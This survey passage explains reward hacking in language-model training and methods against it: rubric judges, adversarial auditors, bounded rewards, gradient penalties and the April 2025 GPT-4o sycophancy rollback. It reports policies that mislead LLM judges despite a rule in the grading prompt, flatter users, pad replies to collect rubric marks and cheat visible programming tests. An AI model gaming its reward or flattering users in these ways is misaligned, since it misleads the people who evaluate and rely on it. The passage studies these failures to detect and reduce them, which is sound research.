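Trainers increasingly use language-model judges to grade qualities that a program can't check, such as whether medical advice is complete or a story is well written. A judge can follow written instructions, so trainers don't have to pay for a new set of human comparisons. But its grades are still a learned proxy, so a policy can exploit the errors in them.

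### Grades, comparisons and rubrics

The simplest judge gives each reply one grade, such as a whole number from 1 to 10. Coarse grades often tie, and if every reply in a group gets an 8, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, get a finer reward by averaging the possible grades, weighted by the judge's probability for each. For example, a reply with a 90% probability of a 7 and a 10% probability of an 8 gets a reward of 7.1, while one with probabilities of 60% and 40% gets 7.4, although 7 is the most likely grade for both. The 0.3 difference may or may not reflect quality, and GRPO can enlarge it either way when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

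A judge can also compare replies in pairs, and each reply's reward can be the share of comparisons it wins. Eight replies form 28 pairs, so this takes 28 judgments instead of eight. If the judge ranks the replies consistently and allows no ties, the shares are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, even when the replies are nearly identical. Every group therefore provides a training signal, but the size of the signal doesn't reflect how much the replies differ.

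A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria, usually written for one prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the marks into a reward with

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the reply meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_j$ is 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid. One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient. Its rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, which allow 34 different totals. A reply that misses one essential criterion scores 0.81, and one that misses one important criterion scores 0.87.

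Using several criteria also makes it rarer for a group of replies to give no training signal because they all get the same score. If the policy meets a criterion 5% of the time, eight replies get identical marks on it 66% of the time. With seven such criteria, independent and equally weighted, all eight totals are equal only 6% of the time. Real criteria overlap, so the benefit is smaller. Once the policy always meets every criterion, all its replies score 1 and the benefit disappears.

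Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 held-out conversations.

| Training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Single grade | 23.9% |
| Single grade, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
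| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the three rubric runs, the judge read the whole rubric but returned a single grade, so the improvement came from telling the judge what to look for, not from adding up marks. Adding up marks did somewhat worse overall in the main experiments.

Those experiments used about 20,000 prompts each for medicine and science. Training with rubrics beat training with the single grade by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so some of the 31% may reflect that judge's errors. The smaller gain is more trustworthy because the multiple-choice questions have an answer key.

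Rubrics are also useful when a program can check the answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty reasoning even when the answer is correct.

### Telling excellent replies from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a critic's errors among the best replies do most of the damage. They assume that the true rewards of the starting policy's replies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy gives out the same scores but may give them to the wrong replies. Let $t(u)$ be the true reward of a reply with proxy score $u$. The best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ then has an average true reward of

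$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,t(u)\,du,\qquad w(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}.$$

The factor $e^{u/\beta}$ concentrates the policy on replies with high proxy scores, so errors in ranking the other replies have little effect. With $\beta=0.1$, a correct proxy raises the average quality of replies from 0.5 to 0.90. The average also reaches 0.90 with a proxy that ranks the worse half of the replies backwards, but only 0.60 with one that ranks the better half backwards. Both faulty proxies rank 75% of random pairs correctly, and all three policies have the same KL divergence from the starting policy, 1.3 nats. If $\beta$ falls to 0.02, the first two policies reach 0.98 while the third drops to 0.52.

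This agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that, for PPO, the most informative test pairs include a high-ranking answer. But the theorem describes the best policy, not the training that leads to it. A policy that starts with poor replies first has to learn from the differences among them, and a mediocre answer that it is likely to give can slow its learning.

The policy rarely writes excellent replies, so Zhang and colleagues collected them from stronger models. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric for each prompt. They then scored the replies, picked the top two and had GPT-4.1 add criteria that separated them. In one example about a patient with serious symptoms, two strong replies tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

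They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the resulting rubrics. Win rates in the table are against Qwen3-8B, the post-trained version of the same base model. Accuracy is how often the rubric's preference between two replies matched GPT-4.1's, with ties counted as errors.

| Rubric | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Accuracy, stronger replies | Accuracy, weaker replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
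| Refined on 1 good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined on 1 great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined on 4 great pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined on 4 great, varied pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The results mostly fit the theory, although the varied pairs raised win rates but slightly lowered accuracy on strong replies. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the policies, which favours the method. The policies' scores on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, also rose, from 0.300 with the first rubrics to 0.351 with the last. In longer runs, policies trained on the first rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. The refined rubrics delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

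### Higher marks for worse replies

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated a judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science rubrics, with either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three newer models from different companies, not used in training, checked the marks. On the starting policy's replies, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical marks and 76% of the science marks, compared with 92% for GPT-OSS-120B.

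Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria the policy had just started to get credit for were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, and the judge's reward kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters behaved like the smaller one in the medical runs with the weak judge.

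The pattern was the same on HealthBench. The medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, giving credit for criteria that a reply met only partly or by implication, or matched only in general topic, but the weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes.

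A stronger judge did not make up for gaps in the rubric. Even when the policy was trained with that judge, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the starting model. The trained policy's replies were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the criteria rewarded the presence of something, so longer replies with more claims could earn more marks, and no judge can deduct marks for faults the rubric doesn't cover.

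Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They have the policy write replies with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely those replies are when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric requires. In all four runs, the gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while the training judge's reward kept rising until about the end of the run.

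A judge's bias is harmful only if it varies with the reply. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount, but can't make them rise while an independent judge's scores fall. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus a reply-dependent bias plus noise, and attributes reward hacking to the bias.

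As a remedy, the dropout method hides a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. Neither makes the judge apply a well-written criterion more accurately.

### Judges that reason before grading

Liu and colleagues tested whether judges that write out their reasoning are better for training policies. They had a gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, grade about 164,000 examples from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 judges on those grades. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, also learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, while the non-reasoning judges, with up to 14 billion, learned only the grades.

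After this training, the two kinds of judge differed much less in how well they agreed with the gold judge, but they had very different effects on policies. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges earned ever higher grades from their own judge but lower ones from the gold judge. Policies trained with reasoning judges earned very high grades from the gold judge too. Giving the non-reasoning judges rubrics written by the gold judge didn't produce strong policies, while making the reasoning judges think longer produced better ones.

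But when Liu and colleagues read the successful replies, they found that the policies had learned a systematic way to mislead judges. It worked despite a rule against such attempts in the grading prompt. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training and is the default judge in the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. On that benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above Gemini 2.5.

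The high gold scores therefore came from reward hacking, which the gold-model design could not detect. The reasoning judges may have learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe a similar risk whenever one model's judgements supervise another, because the reward inherits the supervising model's blind spots. GPT-4.1 and the gold judge both come from OpenAI, so the GPT-4.1 result doesn't show that the same replies would mislead other developers' models.

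### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure in a product involved user ratings. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

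For example, suppose the primary reward model gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while a model of user ratings gives them 0.3 and 0.8. The primary reward alone favours the honest reply. If the trainer adds the two rewards with equal weight, the flattering reply wins by 1.4 to 1.3, even though the primary reward model hasn't changed.

OpenAI's automated evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. The trial measured much the same kind of approval as the new reward, so it was unlikely to expose the fault. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the model.

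OpenAI then promised to add such tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates with volunteers first, and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch even without conclusive numbers. It called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI described a more cautious use of learned rewards in its technical report on Kimi K2 (July 2025). For subjective tasks, the model acts as its own critic, comparing pairs of its replies against several rubrics, including some designed to prevent reward hacking. During training, Moonshot keeps updating the critic on tasks with checkable answers, which ties its judgement to an external standard. Moonshot warned that the rubrics might favour replies that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous.

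### Discriminators for language models

Discriminators also update during training, and they need only examples of good replies, not ratings. Two methods from November 2025 apply them to language models.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, by Ye and colleagues, presents generative adversarial distillation, in which a small student model learns from a stronger teacher's replies without access to the teacher's internal probabilities. The student answers a prompt, and a discriminator scores both this answer and the teacher's. The discriminator trains on the Bradley–Terry loss with the teacher's answer as the winner, and the student trains by policy gradient with the discriminator's score for its answer as the reward. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen student trained this way with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher became comparable to its teacher in an automatic evaluation of chat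 replies.

When Ye and colleagues froze the discriminator instead of updating it, the student began to exploit it within a few hundred steps and its replies grew much longer. Training with the updated discriminator stayed stable. They also found that the two models need to start at similar levels. Without initial supervised training of the student, the discriminator told the two sets of replies apart too easily and the student learned less. Perfect discriminators cause a more severe form of this problem in image generation.

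*Escaping the Verifier*, by Cai and Provilkov, trains a model to reason using only expert answers. A critic compares an expert's answer with the policy's, reasons about them, and either says which is the expert's or declares a tie. Reinforcement learning trains both models, rewarding the critic for identifying the expert's answer and the policy when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. The method outperformed other approaches without an answer checker on number puzzles, mathematics and poetry.

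The tie option makes the reward less noisy late in training, when a forced choice between equally good answers would be nearly random. The critic also trains on the policy's past answers, because otherwise it can forget old tricks and the policy can return to them. Imitation learning can have a similar problem, where the reward keeps shifting as the discriminator changes.

### A reward model that reads the policy's internal states

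*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates a small part of an ordinary reward model in every training round. The reward model's large language-model component stays frozen. A new attention layer reads the policy's last-layer activations for each reply, and a scoring head combines them with the reward model's own representation. After each policy update, R2M trains the attention layer and the scoring head with the Bradley–Terry loss on the highest- and lowest-scoring replies to each prompt.

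The researchers saw the scores within a group become nearly identical late in training, as the replies grew more alike. They therefore added a second loss, the entropy of

$$p_j=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{r_j-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}\right),$$

which is low when one reply stands out from the rest. Because of the division, multiplying all the scores by ten leaves this loss unchanged. It can change the pattern of the scores, but the Bradley–Terry loss has to do the work of widening the gaps.

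The table gives win rates for policies trained with RLOO. AlpacaEval 2 compares chat replies and adjusts for length.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B | Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring head updated, no policy states | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M without updates | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6% in the Llama run. The policy's replies grew about 6% longer during training with R2M and 15% longer with the frozen reward model, so R2M's advantage doesn't come from longer replies. Huang and colleagues report no collapse.

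However, R2M trains on pairs labelled with its own scores, so the training adds no new human judgement. If the reward model overrates a kind of reply, the update can reinforce the mistake. On the summaries, updating only the scoring head lowered the win rate by more than 8 percentage points, which shows that this kind of self-training can do harm. Huang and colleagues argue that random errors cancel out over many groups, but a consistent bias would not.

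### An auditor trained against a hacker

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model $R$ unchanged and train a second critic to recognise when a policy is exploiting it. In the first stage, a policy called the Hacker searches for exploits. A small classifier, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that a reply is genuine. The Hacker's reward is

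$$R(x,y)+0.5\,\log A(x,y),$$

with a KL penalty. As in imitation learning, the logarithm preserves differences between samples that the critic rates as poor. In tests, it led to more verified exploits than a penalty proportional to $1-A$.

The Auditor's genuine examples are replies that people preferred. Its exploit examples are Hacker replies that score higher than the preferred reply and whose activations differ from the rejected reply's in an unusual direction.

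The second stage freezes the Auditor and trains an ordinary policy on $R\cdot A^{\gamma}$. For genuine and exploitative replies that the reward model scored almost the same, the Auditor's estimate $A$ averaged 0.89 and 0.21 respectively. At those values, $\gamma=2$ leaves a genuine reply with 79% of its reward and an exploitative one with 4%. The multiplication makes sense only for positive rewards, because a factor below 1 would raise a negative reward.

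The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B in three tasks. Gaming means passing visible programming tests by cheating, and the last column gives the share of hidden tests passed.

| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | Gaming | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
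| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's replies | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor removed most of the sycophancy that PPO had added, with almost no loss of helpfulness. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's replies helped less, so the Auditor itself accounts for part of the improvement.

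Beigi and colleagues warn that the Auditor gives the Hacker uninformative gradients if it improves too quickly and misses new exploits if it improves too slowly. They therefore update the Auditor once for every five Hacker updates and, after a warm-up, only while the Hacker is fooling it. The Hacker trains against a slowly changing average of recent Auditors, and a store of old exploits keeps the Auditor from forgetting them. Updating the Auditor after every three Hacker updates instead of five raised the final gaming rate from 18.4% to 24.1%, and updating it after every ten raised the rate to 22.2%, though neither change made training collapse.

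Freezing the Auditor for the second stage keeps the reward steady, but policies have learned to exploit frozen reward models under the same conditions. Beigi and colleagues expect the Auditor to remain reliable because the Hacker was optimised more strongly to evade it than an ordinary policy would be. That protection may be limited to exploits similar to the Hacker's, since Auditors trained on sycophancy or length recognised cheating on programming tests only slightly better than chance.

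## New losses, rescaled scores and cautious updates, 2024 to 2026

Retraining a critic alongside the policy means running two learning processes at once. It takes less compute to keep a single reward model and change how it learns from comparisons, how its scores become rewards, or how much weight each score gets in the policy's update. Researchers have tried all three since 2024, mostly on models with at most 8 billion parameters.

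### Restricting what the reward model learns

To keep a reward model from relying on shortcuts such as length or formatting, *InfoRM* (2024) uses an information bottleneck, which Peng and colleagues had already applied to discriminators. An encoder turns each prompt and reply into a Gaussian distribution $q$ over a code $s$, and a small network $g$ scores the code. In simplified form, the loss for a pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$ is

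$$-\log\sigma\big(g(s_w)-g(s_l)\big)+\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s\,|\,x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

The KL terms penalize every feature in the code. Moving one coordinate's mean from 0 to 2 adds 2 nats to the KL, or 0.02 to the loss if $\beta=0.01$, so training keeps that feature only if it lowers the preference prediction loss by at least as much. The penalty removes details that don't help predict the labels, but it doesn't correct bias in the labels themselves. If annotators tend to prefer longer replies, length helps predict their labels enough for training to keep it.

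The code can also help detect reward hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures how far a reply's code lies from those of the supervised model's replies. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which scales distance by the spread in each direction. Reward-hacked replies lay much further away than normal ones and formed a separate cluster. But GPT-4 decided which replies counted as hacked, so the test doesn't cover exploits that GPT-4 would miss.

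Also in 2024, Rui Yang and colleagues proposed regularising the reward model's hidden states, the internal activations from which it computes a score. Designers usually replace a language model's text-generating output layer with a new scoring layer that starts at random values, and the early updates can damage useful features in the rest of the network. Yang and colleagues kept both layers and trained on a mixed loss,

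$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{BT}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{text}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss and $\mathcal L_{\text{text}}$ rewards the network for still being able to generate the preferred replies. This protects general knowledge of language, but it doesn't tell the scoring layer which features people actually value.

### Rewards built from non-negative parts

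Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build each score from many small parts. For each reply, the network estimates a list $\theta$ of factor strengths, and a second list $\Phi$ gives each factor a weight that is the same for all replies. The reward is

$$r(x,y)=\theta^\top\Phi,\qquad \theta\ge0,\;\Phi\ge0.$$

Both lists are random variables, so the model can represent uncertainty about a reply and about the weights. Training adds a KL penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss, and this penalty pulls both lists towards distributions with most values near zero.

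Suppose a short, correct reply has a strength of 0.8 on an accuracy factor and 0.2 on a length factor, while a long, wrong reply has 0.3 and 0.9. With equal weights of 1, the wrong reply wins by 1.2 to 1.0. If training has reduced the length weight to zero, the correct reply wins by 0.8 to 0.3. Duan and colleagues count 761 test pairs, about a quarter of the total, in which near-zero weights suppressed factors that favoured the rejected reply.

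The experiments compared the methods on two small Gemma models, each trained on 40,000 comparisons. The table gives accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same source and on RewardBench.

| Reward model | Gemma 2B, held-out | Gemma 2B, RewardBench | Gemma 2 2B, held-out | Gemma 2 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 68.8% | 64.5% | 74.5% | 75.7% |
| Ensemble | 69.9% | 65.2% | 75.1% | 77.8% |
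| Regularised hidden states | 71.5% | 66.8% | 75.8% | 77.3% |
| Information bottleneck | 71.6% | 71.2% | 73.9% | 79.2% |
| Non-negative factors | 74.2% | 72.5% | 77.2% | 79.7% |

The gains were smaller with the better base model and with more data. With 400,000 comparisons, non-negative factors improved the Gemma 2 model's held-out accuracy by only 2.2 points, and the information bottleneck scored higher on RewardBench (80.7% against 79.5%). On test pairs whose rejected replies were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length was 0.49 for the Bradley–Terry model and 0.12 for the non-negative model.

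Accuracy alone doesn't determine how well a policy learns, so the results of PPO training matter more, and these are mixed. Duan and colleagues tested two policies on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The first policy's average rose from 67.5% to 75.0%, but two benchmarks account for 94% of the gain. One of them is the quiz dataset TriviaQA, where accuracy jumped from 33% to 72%. A reward model for general replies is unlikely to have taught the policy that many facts, so the jump may come largely from a change in how it presents its answers. The second policy's average rose only from 62.1% to 62.3%, and four of the five rival reward models did better, at 62.6% to 63.9%. (These are averages of the eight individual scores, because some of the averages printed in the paper don't match them.)

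Two experts blindly compared 50 pairs of replies from the first policy before and after training. They preferred the trained policy's reply 51% of the time and the original's 31%, with the rest tied.

Because its weights cannot be negative, this scoring layer, unlike an ordinary one, cannot deduct points for a fault. It can only ignore the fault or give less credit elsewhere. The sum also has no upper limit, so a policy can keep raising its reward by exaggerating a factor with a positive weight.

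Some researchers remove bad features after training. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, first reconstruct a reward function by training a network to tell an aligned model's replies from those of its predecessor. They then split this reward into sparse features and flag those whose contribution on known examples of hacking is at least two standard deviations above normal. Further training can drop the flagged part or subtract it:

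$$r=r_{\text{clean}}-\eta\,r_{\text{hack}}.$$

Beigi and colleagues report detecting hacked outputs with over 90% precision, and that the repaired models kept their other abilities to within 3%. But the method needs examples of each kind of hacking, so it can't find an exploit that nobody has noticed.

### Scores that level off

Designers can also leave the reward model as it is and transform its scores. In 2024, Zihao Wang and colleagues proposed a log-sigmoid transformation,

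$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big),$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference score for the prompt, such as a quantile of the starting policy's scores. In 2025, Jiayi Fu and colleagues proposed a reward that is bounded on both sides and centred on the scores of one or more reference replies $y_m$:

$$u(x,y)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_m)\big).$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the average probability that a person would prefer the new reply to a reference reply.

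The slopes in the table show how much reward the policy gains from a small rise in the original score.

| Score minus reference | Log-sigmoid | Slope | Sigmoid | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −6.00 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| −2 | −2.13 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 6 | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Both rewards are designed to flatten at high scores, where a further increase is more likely to come from an error in the reward model than from a better reply. For poor replies, the log-sigmoid stays steep, like the $\log D$ reward in imitation learning, while the sigmoid is as flat at −6 as at 6. Fu and colleagues avoid the flat region at low scores by using references close to the policy's own starting level, so training begins near the steepest part of the curve. With references far better than anything the policy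 can write, the same formula would produce almost no signal.

The log-sigmoid's levelling off at high scores also helps when a reply has to satisfy several reward models. Suppose one reply scores 10 above the reference for helpfulness and 4 below it for harmlessness, while another scores 1 above on both. Adding the raw scores favours the first reply by 6 to 2. Adding the log-sigmoids favours the second by −0.63 to −4.02, because the first reply's extra helpfulness no longer offsets its harm. If the criteria are independent, the sum of the log-sigmoids is the logarithm of the probability that the reply is good on all of them.

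Bounding the reward also makes the KL penalty much more effective against rare, extreme errors, such as the meaningless string in the earlier example that the reward model scored at a million. With a sigmoid reward and $\beta=0.1$, no output's probability can grow by more than a factor of about 22,000, so a string that starts with probability $10^{-12}$ would appear at most about once in 45 million replies.

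Wang and colleagues reported that transformed rewards worked substantially better than untransformed ones for training models to be both helpful and harmless. Fu and colleagues reported a win rate on AlpacaEval 2 at least 5 percentage points above competing methods, and no reward hacking after two full passes through the prompts.

Neither transformation changes the ranking of replies to a prompt when there is only one reward model and one reference. A bad reply that scored above a good one still does, and best-of-$n$ sampling picks the same reply. GRPO can also cancel the effect when it divides by the group's standard deviation, because this enlarges the small gaps between high scores again. The transformations therefore suit algorithms that only subtract the group's average.

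### From flat optima to accurate rewards

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave both the reward model and its scores unchanged and steer the policy towards outputs that the reward model judges accurately. Ideally, they would maximise the average proxy reward $J(\phi)$, where $\phi$ stands for the policy's parameters, minus the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's current replies. Measuring that loss would take new comparisons throughout training. They use the size of the policy gradient instead, and maximise

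$$J(\phi)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2.$$

Their justification starts from the known result that penalising the gradient favours flat optima, where a small change in the parameters hardly lowers the reward. The gradient is zero at the top of every peak, so the penalty differs between peaks only away from the top. A policy in training is never exactly at the top, because its steps are finite and its gradients are noisy. At a distance of 0.01 from the top, the slope is 0.01 on a peak with curvature 1 and 1 on a peak with curvature 100. The penalty on the squared gradient is therefore 10,000 times larger on the sharper peak.

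Next, they connect flatness in the parameters to flatness in the outputs. The proof assumes a policy that outputs a list of continuous numbers, equal to a learned mean plus Gaussian noise $Z$ of fixed size. Changing the parameters shifts the mean, so if nearby parameters earn almost the same reward, so do nearby means. Suppose a shift of up to $D$ costs at most $\hat L$ in average reward, and let $\kappa$ limit how fast the proxy reward's slope can change. The slope at the mean is then at most

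$$G=\frac{\hat L}{D}+\frac{\kappa D}{2}+\kappa\,\mathbb E\|Z\|.$$

Two outputs form a sharp pair if they lie within $\delta$ of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than $K$. If $K/\delta>G$, no sharp pair can occur within a distance $(K/\delta-G)/\kappa$ of the mean, so sharp pairs require unusually large noise. In a one-dimensional example with $D=0.1$, $\kappa=1$, $K/\delta=1$ and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, at most 0.04% of the policy's pairs are sharp when $\hat L=0.05$, and at most 18% when $\hat L=0.07$.

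Finally, they assume that the true reward is smooth, so that two outputs within $\delta$ of each other differ by at most $L\delta$ in true reward. If $K>L\delta$, every sharp pair is an error by the reward model. The resulting increase in the Bradley–Terry loss, compared with the true reward's, is at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P(\text{sharp pair}).$$

With $K=2$, $L\delta=0.1$ and 10% of pairs sharp, this is about 0.025. The maximum share of sharp pairs is smaller at a flatter optimum, so this kind of error is more limited.

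The argument rules out only errors that create sharp peaks. A reward model can also be wrong over a broad, smooth region, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty could then encourage reward hacking. In an extreme case, a policy that always fools a judge gets the same top grade for every reply, so all the advantages are zero and the gradient does not reveal the error.

The other assumptions don't fit language models well either. Text is discrete, and it is unclear how to measure the distance between two replies. Smoothness is especially doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Evidence for the method on language models therefore has to come from experiments.

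### Computing the penalty

Differentiating the squared gradient exactly would require second derivatives of a model with billions of parameters. The researchers estimate the result from two ordinary gradients. Write $\ell=-J$ for the loss and $g=\nabla\ell(\phi)$ for its gradient. They shift the parameters slightly to $\phi+\varepsilon g$, which lowers the reward, and compute the gradient $g'$ there. The combined gradient is

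$$g+\gamma\,\frac{g'-g}{\varepsilon}.$$

$g'$ nearly equals $g$ on a gentle slope, so the correction is small, but the two differ widely on a sharp peak. In the mathematics experiments, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.001, so apart from gradient clipping the formula reduced to $g'$ and the policy followed the gradient at the shifted point.

Both gradients use the same sampled replies, so the method adds little time. On eight processors, generating the replies took 7.4 seconds per step, while the penalty raised the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds. In a small ablation with one run per setting, reusing the replies worked better in three of four cases than sampling new ones at the shifted point, although new samples would fit the theory better.

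### Reference resets

A policy can also reach a flat region without an explicit gradient penalty, because gradient descent with noisy steps tends to drift towards flat regions late in training. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reference resets make use of this tendency. A reset makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, so the policy can move further while the penalty stays strong. In their experiments, they usually reset every 200 steps.

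In theory, resets change nothing that a weaker penalty couldn't. If each stage reaches its optimum, then

$$\pi_k(y)\propto\pi_{k-1}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi_k(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta},$$

so $k$ stages with coefficient $\beta$ lead to the same policy as one long run with $\beta/k$. To test this, the researchers trained Pythia 1B to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. A run with resets and $\beta=0.3$ reached about the same proxy reward after 1,200 steps as a run without resets and $\beta=0.06$, but a significantly higher gold score. Gradually lowering $\beta$ during training helped, though not as much as resets.

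Resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen 0.5B. They made no real difference for Qwen 1.5B (82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them).

During the Pythia run, the gradient norm spiked after each reset while the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm fell, and so did the reward model's loss on the policy's replies. The policy also became less sensitive to random changes in its parameters. This agrees with the theory, but all these quantities changed together, so the run doesn't prove that flatness made the reward model more accurate.

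A test of the explicit penalty at several strengths provides better evidence. A stronger penalty lowered the reward model's loss on the policy's replies. At high strengths, the loss fell below its starting value, which the researchers did not see with a KL penalty or resets.

### Results with three kinds of reward

The table compares the explicit gradient penalty with competing methods on Qwen 2.5 models. The reward-model columns give win rates against reference replies to general instructions, and the other columns give accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

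| Method | Reward model, 1.5B | Reward model, 3B | Rules, 0.5B | Rules, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 21.7% | 44.2% | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 27.6% | 52.8% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Reference resets | 27.1% | 49.2% | – | – | – | – |
| Gradient penalty | 29.2% | 59.2% | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

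The gradient penalty did best in every column. Its advantage with reward models was larger when they were less accurate. When the researchers repeated the whole 1.5-billion-parameter experiment, however, resets did slightly better than the penalty with the most accurate reward model (42.4% against 40.2%).

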